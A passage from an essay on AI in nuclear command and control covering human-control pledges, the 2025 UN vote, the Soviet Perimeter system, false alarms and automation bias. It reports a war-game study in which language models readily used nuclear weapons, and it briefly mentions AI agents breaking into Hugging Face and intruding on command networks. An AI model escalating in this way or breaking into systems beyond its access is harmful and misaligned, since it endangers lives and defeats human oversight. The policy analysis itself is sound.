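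But some people in the American armed forces clearly wanted these lasers. Human Rights Watch found six more programmes after its report came out, and two of the existing systems, Stingray and Dazer, had gone to the Gulf in 1991, though nobody used them. A ban would have been much harder to achieve once soldiers had trained with the weapons and companies had long contracts to make them. Armies do not appear to have used blinding lasers on any large scale since 1995, but the protocol has never had to restrain an army that badly needed the weapon.

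### Where AI could enter a nuclear decision

Nuclear command, control and communications is the network of sensors, computers, radio links and people through which a government detects an attack, decides what to do and sends orders. AI could search satellite and radar data for signs of missiles to give early warning. It could also advise by summarising intelligence, predicting what an enemy will do and ranking possible responses. It could choose targets and revise war plans. At the extreme, it could order a launch itself.

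The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* explains the usual terms for human control. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot attack until the person has selected and approved the target. A person is "on the loop" if the weapon can act without permission but the person can stop it.

Even if a person must make the final decision to launch, AI could still shape that person's view of the situation. A president could decide alone after AI systems had reported the attack, estimated its size and drawn up the list of responses. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who used to run the Pentagon's AI centre, warns in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026) that the worst risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true".

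### What governments have promised

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a joint commitment in a paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference. On 16 November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, made a joint statement in Lima, which Saltini and Pan (2024) describe in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* as an echo of the earlier paper. Congress put a version of the principle into the defence act for 2025, and the Trump administration reaffirmed it in May 2026. The wording differs from text to text.

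| Source | What people must control | Covers warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on use | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Not expressly |
| US defence act for 2025 | "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions | Not expressly |
| Trump administration, May 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes |

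The broader versions sound much stronger because "informing" a decision could include everything from the satellites to the briefing. But no government has said which actions it considers critical, so each can decide how much of the work to give to machines.

The UN General Assembly tried to make the commitment more general in December 2025. Its resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of all nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, and urges nuclear states to publish policies explaining how they will ensure this. The preamble mentions the danger of accidental or unauthorised use, machine errors and shorter decision times, but not the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

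The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research institute RSIS, sets out their reasons. Russia said the nuclear states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly took it up. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command. Pakistan thought it left out other dangers and overlooked differences in how nuclear states run their systems.

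Three of the states that voted no had promised much the same thing in 2022. They were willing to announce human control as their own policy but not to accept it when countries without nuclear weapons demanded it. The United States was also hostile to international rules on AI in general. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States opposed a separate resolution on military AI because the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime". The United States had voted for a similar text a year earlier.

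In 2026 governments repeated the principle more often than they explained it. India's foreign secretary said in February that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control. In November President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement he described goes beyond nuclear weapons, but this is one official's account of a conversation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

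During the same visit, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and made no arms control commitments, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

### Russia and the Perimeter system

Russia says in its report to the 2026 review conference that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its handling of nuclear weapons, under strict oversight by its highest leaders. But it prefers to regulate its own military AI, and it opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. That objection is fair, though it also suits a government that wants no outside rules.

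Russia also inherited the system that comes closest to automatic launch. The Soviet Union brought Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, into service in 1985. Former Soviet officers have described how it worked. Leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the military command, a small crew in a deep bunker could fire rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

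By these accounts, Soviet planners considered a version with no crew and decided against it. They did so decades before anyone promised to keep AI out of launch decisions, and without pressure from the public, who did not know Perimeter existed. They had their own reason to keep people in the system, since a machine that started a war by mistake would have destroyed their country too.

They also had a reason to automate. A leader who was sure the country could strike back after his death had less need to launch at the first warning. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter still existed and was on duty. It is not publicly known whether Perimeter now uses AI.

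### What takes the place of victims

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found it "relatively easy to disavow" a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own. The nuclear taboo helps explain why. People who share it don't need to see the victims of a machine's mistake, because they know what the weapon did in 1945. Campaigners against AI in nuclear command can appeal to that knowledge, as the Red Cross appealed to the memory of the soldiers of 1918 when it campaigned against blinding lasers.

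But self-interest could produce the same promise without any taboo. Political leaders seldom want to hand their most important power to anyone else, and even a general who cares nothing for foreign civilians would not want a computer to start a war. The promise restricts them very little as long as it covers only the launch order. The three Western powers became more reluctant when the General Assembly asked about warning and communications, where they expect AI to be useful. Similarly, under the laser protocol, governments gave up the blinding weapon but kept their rangefinders.

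False alarms give people something more specific to fear. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles and didn't trust the new system. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. People often say Petrov saved the world single-handed, but that may be an overstatement, because he did not control any weapons and other people would have had to confirm an attack before a launch.

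Simple arithmetic shows why he was right to be suspicious. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, the probability that an alarm is real is

*(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) = 0.0098*

or about 1%. An officer who thinks the chance of an attack that day is one in a thousand should put the probability at about 91%, although the alarm is exactly the same. This is why Shanahan's warning matters. An AI adviser that wrongly convinced leaders in a crisis that an attack was likely could make them believe the next false alarm, and people would still be in control at every step.

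Petrov's story is about a disaster that did not happen, but like survivors' testimony, it has a named person and a danger that is easy to follow. The public heard about it only in the 1990s, so it can't have influenced policy during the Cold War. People could also use it to argue for more automation, since better software might have recognised the sunlight.

Films have made the danger familiar. In *WarGames*, released a few months before Petrov's alarm, the American military gives a computer control of its missiles after officers hesitate to fire in a drill, and the computer then cannot distinguish a game from a war. Reagan saw the film that June and asked his top general whether someone could really break into military computers. The general reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought, and in 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security.

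This is a clearer effect on policy than anything historians can show for *The Day After*, probably because Reagan asked a question that experts could check. But the directive was about hackers, not who should control the missiles. Nobody seems to have measured how much such films contributed to the promises of human control. The films may also have drawn attention to the wrong risk. Perry World House notes that public discussion tends to begin with an algorithm that decides to launch by itself, the possibility governments find easiest to rule out.

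### How much the promises would restrain anyone

Nobody can check whether governments keep these promises. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't show what software runs inside a command bunker, and a government could change the software after an inspector left. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recognises this difficulty and recommends that states also limit themselves. The laser protocol has no inspections either, but a doctor who examined a blinded soldier would find burns on the retina. After a nuclear strike, it might be impossible to find out how far a machine's advice had influenced the order.

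A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and less from a submarine close to the coast, so a president might have only minutes to decide. BASIC warns that new technology could push more states towards launching on warning, before they have confirmed an attack. AI could in principle give leaders more time by analysing the data faster. But an army may not feel able to wait if it expects its enemy to use the saved minutes to strike sooner.

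People under such pressure tend to trust machines too much, which psychologists call automation bias. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado aircraft as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and little to go on besides the system's classification. They followed it and fired, killing both airmen.

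This tendency varies from person to person. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to rely on it too much, while those with more experience were more balanced. That gives some reason to hope that training would help. But the participants were ordinary adults with nothing at stake, and nuclear officers can't get much practice at judging real attacks. RSIS points out that there is also little real data with which to train or test the software.

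War games give a hint of what AI advisers might recommend. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and Payne concluded that the nuclear taboo did not restrain the models. By contrast, Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) found that officials and officers in American war games from the Cold War were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even in a game.

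The models' training data presumably included a great deal about Hiroshima and the taboo, so training on text about a stigma may not be enough to make a model act on it. The comparison is rough, because the games had different rules and a model may act differently in a game than in a real crisis. Companies have since replaced all three models. Still, the results are a good reason to worry about an AI system that drafts a president's list of options, since people in survey experiments found a nuclear strike more acceptable when they had first seen a deadlier one.

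To make the promises firmer, the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls for a formal commitment by the nuclear powers and for technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. It also calls on governments to give up plans for prompt retaliation. Giving up those plans would help more than a new definition of human control, because a leader with hours to decide could question the AI system's output.

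### AI dangers without a nuclear stigma

Governments are already trying to agree on rules for military AI unrelated to nuclear weapons. Since 2014, diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval, under the convention that produced the laser protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* shows that most states favour rules. But the convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol.

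In November 2026 the convention's review conference agreed to more talks aimed at developing rules by 2028, but made no firm commitment to restrict autonomous weapons. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes this partly to Russian opposition. The one government that opposed the laser ban in 1995 changed its mind in time. Russia, however, is fighting a war in which drones are essential, and *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes growing use of autonomous weapons in several other conflicts. These weapons already have victims, but armies have also learned how useful they are, so military value looks like a bigger obstacle to restricting them than a lack of victims.

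Existing stigmas could extend to some other AI dangers. A system that helps someone make nerve gas or a deadly virus would provoke the same revulsion as chemical and biological weapons. An AI agent that got into a nuclear command network would alarm even governments that care little about AI safety in general. American and Chinese experts warned in September 2026 that such an intrusion could leave either government with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Later that month, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

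If a loss of control over AI did not involve such weapons, campaigners could not draw on a similar stigma. They could still copy the Red Cross and ask experts to establish exactly what the harm would be. But AI researchers disagree about how likely a loss of control is and how it would happen, whereas eye doctors largely agreed about what a laser does to a retina. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 may have made the danger more concrete for officials, much as the Norinco leaflet did for lasers. However, the US army could cancel a rifle-mounted laser and keep every other laser it valued, while companies and armies expect the most capable AI agents to be among their most valuable assets.
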